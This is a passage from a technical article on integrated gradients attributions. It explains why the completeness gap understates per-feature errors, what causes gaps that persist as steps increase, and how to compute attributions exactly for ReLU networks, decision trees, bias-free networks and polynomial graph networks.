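Let $e_i$ be the per-feature error, the computed attribution of feature $i$ minus its exact integrated gradient. The exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the per-feature errors add up to $\delta$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|\delta| = \Big|\sum_i e_i\Big| \le \sum_i |e_i|.$$

The total absolute error in the attributions is at least as large as the completeness gap, but the gap doesn't show which features have the error. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, so the gap can be small even when individual errors are large. The gap equals the total absolute error only if no two errors have opposite signs.

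A function of three variables shows how bad this can get. Let $F = x_1 + x_2^4 - x_3^4$, with baseline $(0, 0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1, 1)$. All three features equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the integrands are $1$, $4\alpha^3$ and $-4\alpha^3$, and the exact attributions are 1, 1 and −1. With $m = 4$, the right-endpoint rule gives the second feature

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 4\left(\tfrac{1}{64} + \tfrac{8}{64} + \tfrac{27}{64} + 1\right) = 1.5625$$

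and the third −1.5625. Both are 56% too large in magnitude, and the absolute errors add up to 1.125, more than the whole change in output. Yet the attributions sum to 1, exactly as they should.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, $m = 1$ | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Right, $m = 4$ | 1 | 1.5625 | −1.5625 | 0 |
| Right, $m = 8$ | 1 | 1.2656 | −1.2656 | 0 |
| Left, $m = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
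| Left, $m = 4$ | 1 | 0.5625 | −0.5625 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | 1 | −1 | |

The gap is zero in every row because the two quartic terms cancel along the path, leaving $\varphi(\alpha) = \alpha$. Its derivative is constant, and any rule whose weights sum to 1 integrates a constant exactly. Even the row with $m = 1$ and the right rule, which is gradient times input, passes the completeness check.

An exact cancellation like this is contrived, but partial cancellation should be common in images, where many pixels raise the score and many lower it. If the errors of the 150,528 features in a photograph given to Inception were independent, equally large on average and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of features. The gap would then typically be roughly 1/388 of the summed absolute errors. Real errors are not independent, since all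 features share the same nodes and often the same kinks, so the true ratio could be very different.

### The case for the gap as an average indicator

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, use the relative gap to test the numerical accuracy of RiemannOpt, their method for choosing better nodes. They acknowledge that positive and negative errors partly offset each other and that the measure is only a lower bound. They defend it by arguing that nearly perfect attributions must have a gap near zero, while very inaccurate ones will have a large gap on average, even after some cancellation.

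The first half of this follows from the inequality above. The second half is an empirical claim. It is plausible for averages over many images, because the cancellation would have to be nearly complete in most of them to hide large errors. In their own measurements on roughly 40,000 ImageNet photographs, with the classifier InceptionV3, the average relative gap of plain integrated gradients fell from 0.708 with 16 samples to 0.374, 0.166 and 0.066 with 32, 64 and 128. So the gap shrinks as the step count grows, as a measure of integration error should. But these figures can't show how closely the gap follows the per-feature errors, because measuring those errors requires exact attributions. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact attributions for some image classifiers and found average errors of 25 to 45% in the approximate ones.

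The argument therefore supports using the gap to compare integration rules or step counts over many inputs. It gives much less support for using the gap to judge a single heatmap.

### When the output hardly changes

The relative gap can also be large when the attribution errors are small, because its denominator, the change in output, can be close to zero. Take $F = x_1^4 - 0.99\,x_2$, again from zeros to ones. The exact attributions, 1 and −0.99, nearly cancel, so the output changes by only 0.01. With 50 steps, the right-endpoint rule gives 1.0404 and −0.99. The first is about 4% too large and the second is exact, but the gap is 0.0404, which makes the relative gap 404%.

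Such inputs are not rare. A photograph of a dog may get about the same score for "camera" as a black image, even though individual pixels raise and lower that score considerably. To keep a single sample with almost no output change from dominating the result, *Causal Integrated Gradients* divides the sum of the absolute gaps across all samples by the sum of their absolute output changes, a ratio that forecasters call the weighted absolute percentage error. The paper reports only absolute gaps for two biological datasets in which such samples are more common.

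Another safeguard is to set a minimum for the denominator. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), which explains the predictions of graph networks for porous crystals, uses a minimum of $10^{-6}$. This prevents division by zero, but it would have no effect in the example above, where the change of 0.01 is already larger than the minimum. Dividing by the summed absolute attributions works better there and gives 2.0%, which describes the errors fairly.

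A large change in output can instead make a large error look small. If a logit rises by 20, a relative gap of 5% is an absolute gap of 1, which may be more than the attribution of any single pixel.

### Gaps that more steps do not close

Ordinary integration error goes to zero as the step count $m$ grows, even if kinks make the decline uneven. When a gap remains large, doubling $m$ three or four times helps identify the cause. If the gap levels off at a non-zero value, the quadrature rule is probably not the cause, and the value is often a clue to what is.

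When the output jumps along the path, the gap approaches minus the sum of the jumps as the number of steps grows. For example, let $F = x_2 + H(x_1 - \tfrac12)$, where $H$ is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The output rises by 2, and half of that rise is a jump at the middle of the path. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero on both sides of the jump, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0 and the gap approaches −1.

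This is why Sundararajan and colleagues require the model to be continuous everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves completeness in its appendix under a condition that explicitly rules out jumps. The output may change by at most a constant times the distance moved, and the model must be differentiable at almost every position on every path. The first part of this condition allows ReLU kinks but excludes decision trees.

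Models with jumps need a different method. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) replaces the jump with increasingly steep continuous functions and takes the limit of their attributions. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes the resulting method for decision trees. Between jumps, the method integrates gradients as usual. At each jump, it splits the change in output among the features using the Shapley formula, which averages the change each feature causes over every order in which the features could cross the jump. In the example, the jump depends only on $x_1$, so $x_1$ receives the missing 1.

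Evaluating $\varphi$ on a fine grid can reveal a jump and takes only forward passes. Halving the grid spacing roughly halves the largest difference between neighbouring values if the output is smooth or has only kinks, but leaves that difference the same if there is a jump. The test also distinguishes a jump from a very steep but continuous rise. A coarse integration rule misses both, but a fine enough one captures the rise.

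During training, dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. If it is still active when someone computes attributions, each gradient comes from a slightly different network. Using more integration steps averages out the randomness in the gradients, but the two outputs used for the gap are each computed with a new random selection of units, so the gap keeps fluctuating by about as much as the output does.

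Running the model twice on the same input reveals any randomness from dropout. In PyTorch, the remedy is to put the model into evaluation mode, as Captum's introductory example does. The example also fixes the random seeds, but that alone would make the result repeatable without giving every evaluation the same dropout pattern. Evaluation mode also matters for batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales each example using the others in its batch, so the points along the path would influence one another's outputs.

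Someone who computes the gap by hand may mismatch the targets by attributing one class's logit but comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in another class's logit or in the probability. As the number of integration steps increases, the gap then converges to the difference between that change and the change in the attributed logit.

Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* appears to contain such a mismatch for classifiers with one output $p$, the probability of class 1. For target 0, the quantity to explain is $1 - p$, and the code correctly flips the sign of the gradients. But the function that computes the gap flips the output for target 1 instead, using $-p$ for target 1 and $1 + p$ for target 0. If $p$ rises by 0.4, exact attributions for target 1 sum to 0.4, but the function compares that sum with −0.4 and reports a gap of 0.8. The error does not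 affect the attributions. Recomputing the gap from the scalar function that was differentiated exposes this kind of error.

The gap must be computed with the baseline the path started from, under the same settings. This can go wrong in language models, where the baseline is often another text. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) explain how uncertain a classifier built on a language model is about an answer, using prompts with other questions as baselines. They cut or pad each baseline to the length of the original prompt, and keep the original's token position information and its attention mask, which marks the positions the model should ignore.

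The model may assign this prepared baseline a different uncertainty than it assigns the same prompt processed normally. The attributions add up to the difference from the prepared baseline, so comparing their sum with the difference from the normal baseline leaves a permanent gap. Even a gap of zero doesn't prove that the attributions explain the difference the user had in mind. Achara and colleagues check the effect of the preparation separately.

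Swapping the input and baseline can reveal whether the function being attributed depends on which one is the input. The midpoint and Gauss-Legendre rules have symmetric nodes, so the swapped run evaluates gradients at the same points in reverse order, and every attribution and the gap should change only in sign. If the gap changes in size, the two runs used different functions, perhaps because each took its attention mask from its own input.

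**Attributions without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$.** Captum's `multiply_by_inputs=False` option leaves out this factor and returns the average gradients. Captum still computes the gap from these values, so it compares a sum of gradients with a change in output. For the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from 0 to 2, the average gradient is ½ and the output changes by 1, so the reported gap is −0.5 even when the integration is exact. Multiplying the returned values by $x - x'$ before summing gives the correct gap. A test in which every feature goes from 0 to 1, like most of the small examples here, would not reveal the problem because the missing factor is 1.

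**Uneven weights along the path.** Some variants deliberately multiply the gradient at position $\alpha$ by a weight $g(\alpha)$. The sum of their exact attributions then differs from $F(x) - F(x')$ by

$$\int_0^1 \big(g(\alpha) - 1\big)\,\varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

which, as Kamalov and colleagues note, is not zero in general. In their own method, with baselines drawn uniformly from the path, the weight is $g(\alpha) = \alpha$. Integration by parts shows that the attributions then add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output along the path. That average is also the average output of the drawn baselines, so it, and not $F(x')$, belongs in the check.

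Guided integrated gradients is a variant that steers its path around regions with large gradients. Swain and Singhi measured an average relative gap of 0.786 for it with 16 samples, and still 0.612 with 128. They point out that the path it follows in practice depends on the number and positions of the samples, so adding steps changes the path as well as the sum. Fixing the path first and then refining the sum along it would separate the two effects.

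Once the quadrature error is small enough, only floating-point rounding error remains in the gap. Feng and colleagues tested a polynomial network for which eight Gauss-Legendre nodes are exact in theory, and at eight nodes the gap dropped to the rounding level of single precision. In Captum's introductory example, the two gaps are $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ and $-4.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Each is one unit in the last binary digit, because the attributions sum to about −3.15 and −5.42, and neighbouring single-precision numbers of those sizes are that far apart.

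Gaps like these are harmless, but the 16-bit formats common in large language models are much coarser. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a logit rises from 19 to 20, rounding in the two outputs alone can shift the measured change by up to 0.125, or 12.5%. To diagnose rounding, repeat the calculation in single or double precision and see whether the gap shrinks. (Captum rounds the weights to single precision even for a double-precision model, so a relative gap of around $10^{-8}$ may remain there.)

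**Approximated path derivatives.** On a straight path, each feature moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, which can be computed exactly. The path in *Causal Integrated Gradients* follows assumed causal relations between features, and the method estimates part of the rate of movement from the difference between successive points. With 100 steps on synthetic data, the method's weighted relative gap was between 0.0014 and 0.0020, compared with less than $10^{-7}$ for ordinary integrated gradients.

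The comparison overstates how much the methods' integration errors differ in general. The explained model was a linear regression, for which ordinary integrated gradients has no quadrature error, and a gap below $10^{-7}$ is what single-precision rounding would produce. The larger gap roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled, but the error of the sum and the error of the estimated derivatives both shrink at this rate, so the paper's test does not separate them. More steps would not close the gap if an implementation kept the spacing of the finite differences fixed. Varying that spacing separately from the step count would show which error dominates.

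### Checks on the individual attributions

All of these diagnoses concern the total. Detecting errors that cancel between features requires a second calculation and a comparison feature by feature.

The simplest check is to double $m$ and see how much each attribution changes. For a smooth integrand, the error of the left and right rules is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so doubling $m$ removes about half the error, and the change is about as large as the error that remains. In the example with a gap of zero, the right-endpoint attribution of $x_2$ falls by 0.297, from 1.5625 to 1.2656, when $m$ goes from 4 to 8, and the remaining error is 0.266. The midpoint rule's error shrinks by a factor of about four when $m$ doubles, so the remaining error is about a third of the change.

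The metal-organic frameworks paper applies this check alongside the completeness gap. A score counts as stable if doubling the steps changes it by no more than $10^{-4}$ electronvolts plus 5% of its value. The fixed allowance keeps scores near zero from failing over trivial differences. For one network's joint attributions, going from 256 to 512 steps also raised the share of materials with a relative gap within 5%, from 96.42% to 99.18%.

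Doubling the step count can also miss errors. On $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from 0 to 2, the right-endpoint rule gives 0 with both one step and two, so the attribution looks stable even though it should be 1. The gap of −1 reveals the error. When the integrand has kinks, it is safer to use several step counts, not all of them powers of two, and to check the gap as well.

Another option is to compare two rules that use a similar number of gradient evaluations. The left and right sums are a poor pair because they share nearly all their nodes. For each feature they differ only by $(g_i(0) - g_i(1))/m$, where $g_i$ is that feature's integrand, so they agree whenever the integrand starts and ends at the same value, whatever it does in between. The midpoint and Gauss-Legendre rules, both of which Captum offers, are a better pair because most of their nodes differ. With three nodes on the one-variable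 network, they give 0.667 and 0.556, and the disagreement is a warning that neither is reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, since with two nodes both rules give exactly 1 only because of where the kink lies.

Many users care mainly about which features rank highest, and they can check directly whether the ranking changes when $m$ doubles. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models. The tool ranks input fields, such as temperature or precipitation at a given time, by their share of the summed absolute attributions. Errors that cancel in the gap can still distort these shares. In the example $x_1 + x_2^4 - x_3^4$, each feature's exact share is a third, but the right-endpoint rule with four steps gives 24%, 38% and 38%.

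*SwiftLoop* (2026) uses rank stability to justify using very few nodes. It studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and uses attributions to train a predictor of which positions need further processing. Attributions computed with two or three midpoint nodes had rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.99 with those computed with four, and led to similar trade-offs between accuracy and computation. That is enough to train the predictor, but four nodes also give only a rough approximation, so the correlations don't show how close any of these attributions are to the exact ones.

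A stable ranking also does not mean that the values are right. Achara and colleagues show this with controlled examples in which the ranking stays the same but the attributions are inaccurate. They also rank tokens by a magnitude that combines the contributions of each token's embedding coordinates and discards their signs. These magnitudes are not expected to add up to the change in output, so the completeness check uses the signed contributions instead.

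In the simplest case of a correct ranking with wrong values, an error multiplies every attribution by the same factor, as happens with Alibi's trapezoid weights. The order of the features stays the same at every step count, so a ranking check can never detect the error, but the completeness gap can.

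## Computing the integral exactly

Measuring the per-feature errors requires exact values for comparison. Sotoudeh and Thakur published ExactLine, the first algorithm to give exact attributions for deep ReLU networks. It finds every break point on the path and computes one gradient for each linear piece between break points.

### Following the path through a ReLU network

A linear layer turns a straight line into another straight line. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the value entering each ReLU of the first layer therefore moves at a constant rate, from some $q$ at the baseline to some $r$ at the input. If $q$ and $r$ have opposite signs, it crosses zero exactly once, at

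$$\alpha = \frac{q}{q - r}.$$

ExactLine computes this position for every unit that changes sign and sorts these positions. No unit switches on or off between two neighbouring positions, so the layer acts linearly there and the path stays straight.

The next layer receives a chain of straight segments instead of a single line. ExactLine treats each segment as a path of its own, looks for sign changes inside it and cuts it further. After the last layer it has a list of points $P_1, P_2, \ldots, P_n$ from baseline to input, and the exact attribution of feature $i$ is

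$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n-1} \big(P_{r+1,i} - P_{r,i}\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\!\left(\frac{P_r + P_{r+1}}{2}\right).$$

This is a quadrature rule with one node in the middle of each piece and the length of the piece as its weight. Unlike the Gauss-Legendre or trapezoid rule, it needs a new set of nodes for every input. (*SyReNN* prints the formula with the two endpoints of each piece swapped, which would reverse the sign of every attribution.)

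Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the pieces with a small network that takes an applicant's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

$$\text{approval} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7\,\text{age} + \text{income} + 3), \qquad \text{premium} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{age} - 1.3\,\text{income} + 3).$$

The path leads from a 20-year-old who earns \$30,000 to the same person at 30, earning \$50,000. The value entering the approval ReLU rises from −1 to 2 along the path and crosses zero at $\alpha = ⅓$. The value entering the premium ReLU falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at $\alpha = ⅔$. The two crossings divide the path into three equal pieces, and in each piece age grows by 3.33 years and income by 6.67 thousand dollars.

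| Piece | Gradient of the approval score (age, income) | Contribution of age | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ⅓ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | (−1.7, 1) | −5.67 | 6.67 |
| ⅔ to 1 | (−1.7, 1) | −5.67 | 6.67 |
| Whole path | | −11.33 | 13.33 |

The attributions sum to 2, which matches the rise in the approval score from 0 to 2. A right-endpoint sum with four steps evaluates the gradient at ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Three of these four nodes lie beyond the kink, so the sum gives the active part of the path a weight of ¾, although its length is ⅔. The resulting attributions are −12.75 and 15. Their errors, about −1.42 and 1.67, partly cancel, so the completeness gap is only 0.25. The relative gap is a better guide here. It is 12.5%, the same as the relative error of each feature, because one kink switches on both partial derivatives at the same point.

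A second layer breaks that agreement. Suppose it subtracts the premium from the approval score and applies another ReLU. At the four endpoints of the old pieces, the value entering the new ReLU is −4, −2, 1 and 2. It changes sign only in the middle piece, two-thirds of the way through, which adds a break point at $\alpha = 5/9$. The gradient is zero before that point, (−3.7, 2.3) from there to ⅔, and (−1.7, 1) on the last third. The exact attributions are therefore

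$$10\left(-\tfrac{3.7}{9} - \tfrac{1.7}{3}\right) \approx -9.78 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 20\left(\tfrac{2.3}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 11.78,$$

which again sum to 2. The four-step right-endpoint sum now gives −8.5 and 10. The relative gap is 25%, while the two attributions are too small in magnitude by 13% and 15%.

Merging two neighbouring pieces can change the attributions even if the output continues along the same straight line. For example, suppose $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - ¾) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - ¾)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The output is zero all along the path, but both partial derivatives jump at ¾, and the exact attributions are ¼ and −¼. A single merged piece, with its gradient taken at ½, would give 0 for both. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore require the full gradient, not just the slope along the path, to be constant on each piece. They prove that cutting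 the path wherever a ReLU's input changes sign satisfies this condition.

### The CIFAR10 measurements of 2019

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to test the usual practice of the time, a left-endpoint sum with enough steps for the attributions to add up to roughly the change in output. For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they computed the exact attributions for every test image against a black baseline. They then found a step count that met this criterion and measured how far the sampled attributions were from the exact ones.

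In a second experiment, they increased the number of samples until the approximation was within 5% of the exact attributions. Some small sample counts met this threshold by chance. For example, five samples might give an accurate result while four or six gave a poor one. To exclude these cases, they also required the error to stay within 5% when up to five more samples were added.

| Network | Mean relative error when the attributions roughly added up | Pieces on the path | Samples for 5% error: left | Right | Trapezoid |
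|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The errors of 24 to 45% are large, but the paper gives no tolerance for "roughly". It defines the step count only with an "approximately equal" sign and notes that such counts range from 20 to 1,000 in practice. Errors of this size are unsurprising if the authors stopped at a relative gap of 30%, but if they stopped at 1%, the completeness check is close to useless for these networks. The paper also doesn't write out its formula for the relative error. An average over pixels would give great weight to pixels whose exact attribution is nearly zero, because a tiny absolute error there is a huge relative one. The result is good evidence that attributions can pass a loose check and still be substantially wrong, but a user can't infer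 from it what error to expect at a given gap.

The sample counts rest on a clearer criterion, but they are probably too low because Sotoudeh and Thakur left out cases that needed more than 1,000 samples. They do not report how many cases they left out. The counts also show how much a better rule helps on real ReLU networks, which theory does not settle. The trapezoid rule's average sample count was 33% lower than the left rule's on the small network, 39% lower on the medium one and 17% lower on the large one. These reductions are useful but small compared with those for smooth functions. For $x_1^3 x_2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, reaching an error of 5% takes 40 steps with the left rule and 5 with the trapezoid rule.

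On each network, the trapezoid rule did worse than the left and right rules for some images, as expected when the integrand has jumps. Sotoudeh and Thakur still recommend it as the better default, and *SyReNN* reports that the official integrated gradients code later switched to it.

### What exactness costs

Exact attributions for the large network took about 14,000 gradients per image, some 52 times as many as the left rule needed for an error of 5%. For the small network, they took 19 times as many. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest using ExactLine for small networks. For larger ones, they suggest using ExactLine to compute exact attributions for a test set before deployment, finding how many samples an approximate rule needs, and using that number from then on.

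A layer of $d$ ReLUs can cut each piece it receives into at most $d + 1$ parts, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, up to $(d + 1)^l$ after $l$ layers. The loan network, with two ReLUs in one layer, reaches its maximum of three. Trained networks stay far below the maximum because most units keep the same sign along the whole path. *SyReNN* cites a proof by Hanin and Rolnick that, in randomly initialised networks, the expected number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of units.

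Finding the pieces is fast for networks of moderate size. On a desktop processor, *SyReNN* partitioned 100 lines in 20.8 seconds for the small CIFAR10 network, 183.3 for the medium one and 615.5 for the large one, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line. Computing the gradients takes additional time.

In 2019, ExactLine took over an hour on large networks built for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with a thousand classes. Most of that time went into max pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window of the image, so the algorithm has to find every point where a different value becomes the largest. Storing the network's internal activations for thousands of break points often took hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the implementation had to work through the line in sections.

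An alternative is to walk along the line one piece at a time, as *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) does to study how densely the pieces lie. Its algorithm starts at one end, computes the smallest step that makes any unit change sign, moves there and repeats. This should avoid the memory problem because it only needs the activations at its current position. The running time still grows with the number of pieces multiplied by the number of units, and integrated gradients would also need a separate gradient for each piece.

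"Exact" here means free of quadrature error. Both programs compute the break points in floating-point arithmetic, so each point may be very slightly misplaced. Sotoudeh and Thakur found these errors too small to matter in practice.

### Smooth activations, softmax and attention

ExactLine does not work with smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU. Their gradient changes continuously along the path, so the path cannot be divided into a finite number of pieces with a constant gradient on each. For tanh, Sotoudeh and Thakur mention linear approximations with guaranteed error bounds as future work. These would give bounds on the attributions but not exact values.

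There is one simple exception. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a closed form for networks with a single layer, $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is any differentiable function of one number. Along a straight path $w \cdot x$ changes at a constant rate, so every feature's integrand is the same function of $\alpha$ multiplied by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The features must then share the change in output in proportion to these factors:

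$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \frac{w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)}{w \cdot (x - x')}\,\big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

If the denominator is zero, $w \cdot x$ does not change along the path, and the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ times the constant slope of $H$. Janizek and colleagues bounded the number of steps for a one-layer softplus network, but the formula gives that network's attributions exactly, without any steps. With a second non-linear layer, the features' integrands no longer have the same shape, so the formula fails.

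The same formula also gives exact attributions for the probability in many two-class classifiers, which are ReLU networks that apply the logistic function to a single logit. On each piece of the path, the logit is linear in the features, so the classifier behaves like a one-layer network. Applying the formula to each piece and adding the results gives the exact attributions. This generally doesn't work for softmax over three or more classes, because each probability depends on several logits that change at different rates. The simplest alternative is to explain the logit. If the probability is needed, Gauss-Legendre quadrature with a few nodes inside each piece should be very accurate, because the integrand is smooth there.

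No transformer block is piecewise linear. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities and passes the resulting scores through a softmax, and layer normalisation divides by a spread computed from the current example. (Batch normalisation preserves piecewise linearity in evaluation mode, where it multiplies and adds fixed numbers.) A finite sum therefore remains the normal method for transformers. *LIG* (2026), which traces contributions between the tokens inside each layer of the language model BERT, typically uses a right-endpoint sum with 32 steps.

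### Decision trees

The output of a decision tree changes only in jumps, so the exact attributions come from crediting each jump to the feature that causes it. Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, turns this into a complete algorithm for trees and for ensembles of trees. A split on feature $j$ at threshold $c$ can matter only at the path position

$$\alpha = \frac{c - x'_j}{x_j - x'_j},$$

and only if the path is in that branch of the tree when it gets there. The algorithm collects these positions, evaluates the prediction just before and just after each one, and gives the difference to feature $j$.

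Suppose a tree returns 0 for applicants under 25. For older applicants, it returns 1 if their income is below \$45,000 and 3 if it is higher. On the path of the loan example, the applicant turns 25 at $\alpha = ½$, and the prediction jumps from 0 to 1. Income passes \$45,000 at $\alpha = ¾$, and the prediction jumps from 1 to 3. Age gets an attribution of 1 and income gets 2, which add up to the whole change in output. Another split on income at \$45,000 in the branch for applicants under 25 would contribute nothing, because the path leaves that branch before income reaches \$45,000.

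When the path crosses thresholds on two features at once, Hentschel suggests splitting the jump between them, much as the Shapley formula does, and expects such ties to be rare. For classifiers, the method explains the raw score, not the probability.

### Networks without biases

Instead of adapting the integration to the model, one can design the model so that the integral becomes easy. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, do this with networks that are nonnegatively homogeneous, which means that

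$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \qquad \text{for all } \alpha \ge 0.$$

Making an input half as strong halves the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives $\alpha\,\partial_i F(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\partial_i F(x)$, where $\partial_i F$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$. For positive $\alpha$ the factor cancels, so the gradient is the same at every point between zero and the input. With a baseline of zero the integrand is constant, and a single gradient gives the exact answer:

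$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is gradient times input, the method that assigned no attribution to the only feature of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It failed because of the constants in that function. ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling, average pooling and multiplication by weights all pass a positive scaling factor through unchanged, but adding a constant, or bias, does not. Deleting the bias from every layer therefore makes many common image classifiers homogeneous. Scaling the input by a positive factor then never changes the sign of a unit, so the path from zero to the input is a single piece in ExactLine's terms.

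Hesse and colleagues prove a more general version for functions with $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$, where the attribution is gradient times input divided by $k$. The polynomial $x_1^2 x_2$ has $k = 3$. At $(1, 1)$, gradient times input is $(2, 1)$, and dividing by 3 gives the exact attributions, ⅔ and ⅓.

Biases help a network fit its data, so removing them could have made the fit much worse. To measure the effect, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They also compared gradient times input with numerically computed integrated gradients, and averaged the relative difference over pixels and images.

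| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference from integrated gradients with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest scores. The loss of accuracy is small but not always negligible. For ResNet-50, the error rate rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, about a fifth more mistakes. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing the effect on the model at hand before adopting the method.

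They attribute the remaining differences of up to 1.2% to numerical integration. But a sum whose weights add to 1 has no quadrature error on a constant integrand. More likely causes are rounding or a node at the baseline, where every ReLU is at its kink and the gradient that software returns may differ from the gradient along the rest of the path.

The main advantage is speed during training. Some training methods penalize certain attributions, for example to stop a model from relying on features that should not matter, so they must compute attributions at every step. With ResNet-50, one training iteration took 0.0086 seconds with the single gradient and 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long, with expected gradients using 32 random samples. In a test that predicted ten-year survival from health survey data, expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match the single gradient's accuracy.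 With more samples, expected gradients did slightly better, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the fixed baseline and the missing biases.

The shortcut depends on the zero baseline. If the loan network has no biases, its premium is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{age} - 1.3\,\text{income})$. On the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(20, 30)$, the premium rises from 0 to 1, and one gradient gives the exact attributions, 40 and −39. On the path from $(20, 30)$ to $(30, 50)$, the same network has a kink at $\alpha = 1/6$, so one gradient is not enough. A designer can build in a different baseline by subtracting it from every input before training, but cannot change it afterwards. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet models already subtracts the average colour, so the zero input is a uniform image of that colour rather than black.

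Homogeneity also constrains what the network can compute, because a zero input must produce a zero output. But reducing an image's contrast multiplies all logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. In an experiment by Hesse and colleagues, lower contrast sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet and had no effect on the version without biases.

### Polynomial graph networks

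Integrated gradients can be computed exactly from any baseline when the network's logits are polynomials in the input features. Feng and colleagues build such a network, PolyGIN, and integrate its gradient with just enough Gauss-Legendre points to be exact. They call the combination APEX. PolyGIN is a version of the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which processes a graph, such as a molecule, by repeatedly adding each node's features to those of its neighbours and transforming the result.

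PolyGIN replaces the parts of GIN that are not polynomial. In place of ReLU it uses

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2,$$

with a learned $\theta$ for each component, and in place of normalisation it multiplies each component by a learned constant. The number of nodes then follows from the degree of the polynomial:

1. The input features have degree 1.
2. Adding neighbours, multiplying by weights and rescaling are linear operations, so they leave the degree as it is.
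3. Each block applies $\sigma$ once, and squaring at most doubles the degree. After $L$ blocks the degree is at most $2^L$.
4. Taking a partial derivative lowers the degree by at least one, to at most $2^L - 1$. On a straight path every feature is a linear function of $\alpha$, so the integrand is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of at most this degree.
5. A Gauss-Legendre rule with $m$ nodes is exact up to degree $2m - 1$, so it is enough that $2m - 1 = 2^L - 1$, or $m = 2^{L-1}$.

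With one block, a single gradient taken halfway along the path gives the exact integral. The number of nodes needed doubles with each additional block, so four blocks need eight nodes, eight need 128, and ten need 512, which is more than most people would use for an ordinary approximation. Repeated squaring can also make the values inside the network very large. The learned rescaling helps limit this but doesn't guarantee stability, and Feng and colleagues keep to moderate depths.

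Their experiments used four blocks, so the completeness gap fell to the rounding level at eight nodes. The standard sum, the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule still had visible gaps at small numbers of evaluations. The degree argument applies to each feature separately, so the individual attributions are exact as well as their total. The accuracy comes from applying Gauss-Legendre quadrature to a polynomial, and Captum's default of 50 nodes would also be exact on this network. Eight nodes are known to be enough because the architecture bounds the polynomial's degree.

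Feng and colleagues compared the accuracy of PolyGIN and GIN on five datasets, with ten training runs each. BA-Shapes is an artificial graph in which the network has to recognise a node's role in small house-shaped patterns. Graph-SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews converted into graphs. The other three datasets concern properties of molecules.

| Dataset | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | Training epochs, GIN | Training epochs, PolyGIN |
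|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29% | 96.43% | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| BBBP | 89.90% | 89.85% | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE | 83.62% | 84.34% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 90.95% | 90.23% | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78% | 80.98% | 100 | 800 |

PolyGIN lost less than one percentage point on four datasets and gained 0.72 points on BACE, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. The two networks have nearly the same number of parameters, but PolyGIN trained for two to eight times as many epochs on three of the datasets. One drawback of the polynomial design may therefore be longer training.

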